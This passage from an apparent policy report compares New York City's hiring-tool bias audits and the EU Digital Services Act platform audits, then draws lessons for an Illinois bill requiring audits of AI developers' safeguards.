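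New York City has required audits of automated tools that employers use to screen or rank job applicants since 2023. Under Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 18/30, or 0.6. The city prescribes this calculation, so auditors know what to measure. But the law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer who publishes 0.6 can keep using the tool without violating this law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so an employer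 with a low ratio has a reason not to publish it.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, much as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

The study could not show how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law applies only to a tool that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, and the city's rules narrowed this to tools whose output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a human. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the tool less weight than that, and then publish nothing. One of the study's main findings is that outsiders cannot tell such an employer from one that uses no tool or one that is ignoring the law. Better auditors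 would not have solved this problem, because it comes from the law's wording.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Auditing Work* (2024) after interviewing 16 experts and practitioners. They found that the law did not clearly define which tools it covers or what makes an auditor independent. Auditors, employers and the companies that sell the tools had to decide for themselves what these terms meant in practice, and did so in ways that failed to protect applicants.

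Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcing the law. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025, perhaps partly because the city's helpline failed to pass complaints on. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the helpline, 75% of the calls about these tools never reached the department.

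The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. This suggests that the department had not looked hard enough, though some of the 17 might prove lawful after a full investigation.

Relying on complaints was a poor design in any case, because applicants rarely know that an algorithm rejected them, particularly if the employer hasn't published the notice that would tell them. A victim of an attack planned with the invented assistant would rarely know either that a filter had failed. The city's fines gave employers little reason to publish an unflattering audit. They are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of unlawful use can count as a separate violation.

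### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act has produced a larger set of audits. Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Platforms published the first reports in late 2024.

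Large accounting firms did much of the work. For example, EY audited Google's services and KPMG audited TikTok. Other auditors included the consulting firm FTI, which audited X, and Holistic AI, an AI assessment company, which audited Wikipedia. Under the Act, an auditor cannot provide the platform with other services on the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It also cannot audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. These rules are stricter than those in SB 315, but platforms still choose and pay their auditors.

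Under the Commission's audit rules, a negative conclusion about any single duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform with one late notice can receive the same opinion as a platform with serious failures. A platform with 80 duties and an independent 97% chance of satisfying the auditor on each would have only about a 9% chance of avoiding a negative opinion (0.97⁸⁰). The share of negative conclusions is more informative than the overall opinion, but it counts a missing contact address as much as a failure to protect children.

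Some of the most important duties were the hardest to assess. Platforms must identify systemic risks, such as harm to public debate or to minors, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. Meeting the "effective" standard takes more than proving that a measure exists. But there was no agreed test of whether a recommendation algorithm had become less harmful, so firms invented their own criteria, as Brown describes.

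Auditors who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why. In the first round of audits, some gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. This avoided a clash with the regulator but left readers without an independent view on the most disputed subjects. An AI auditor might face the same choice if a state were suing a developer over the safeguard under audit.

If an audit is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt a report that explains how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justifies doing something else. It later publishes this report with the audit, which gives the next year's auditor a public record of the platform's promises to check. The procedure works best for faults with an obvious fix, such as an incomplete database of advertisements, and less well when there is no agreement on which measures would be effective.

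The heaviest consequences under the Digital Services Act have not come from audits. In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising database and its restrictions on researchers' access to data. The Commission had opened that investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports appeared. Enforcement under the Act has still been much stronger than in New York City.

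### Which of these faults Illinois could repeat

SB 315 avoids the main fault in New York City's wording. It applies to developers based on computing power and revenue, so they can't escape it by claiming that humans make the final decisions. From January 2027, large developers must also register with the state, which will publish a list of them, making a missing audit report easy to notice. However, the computing figures still come from the developers, and a company just below the threshold has a reason to choose low estimates.

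The attorney general also won't have to wait for complaints, because developers must send in their redacted audit reports every year. Someone in that office will need enough technical knowledge to recognise a weak report. The state can pay for that expertise by charging developers for the cost of administering the law.

Illinois is most likely to repeat the fault of missing criteria. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these do not supply criteria for AI safeguards. The first auditors may devise their own or concentrate on procedures, as happened under the Digital Services Act. New standards could help fill the gap, because the law requires developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards. If a standards body published a method for measuring a filter's miss rate before 2028, auditors could ask why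 a developer hadn't adopted it.

A federal law could replace the Illinois audit before it has much effect. SB 315 lets developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state judges that the federal requirements, including independent audits, are at least substantially equivalent. The White House accord is unlikely to qualify as written, because it has no reporting deadlines and no detailed rules for auditors. If no federal substitute appears, the state agency can recommend changes to the law in its first yearly report, due by 1 January 2029, after about one round of audits.
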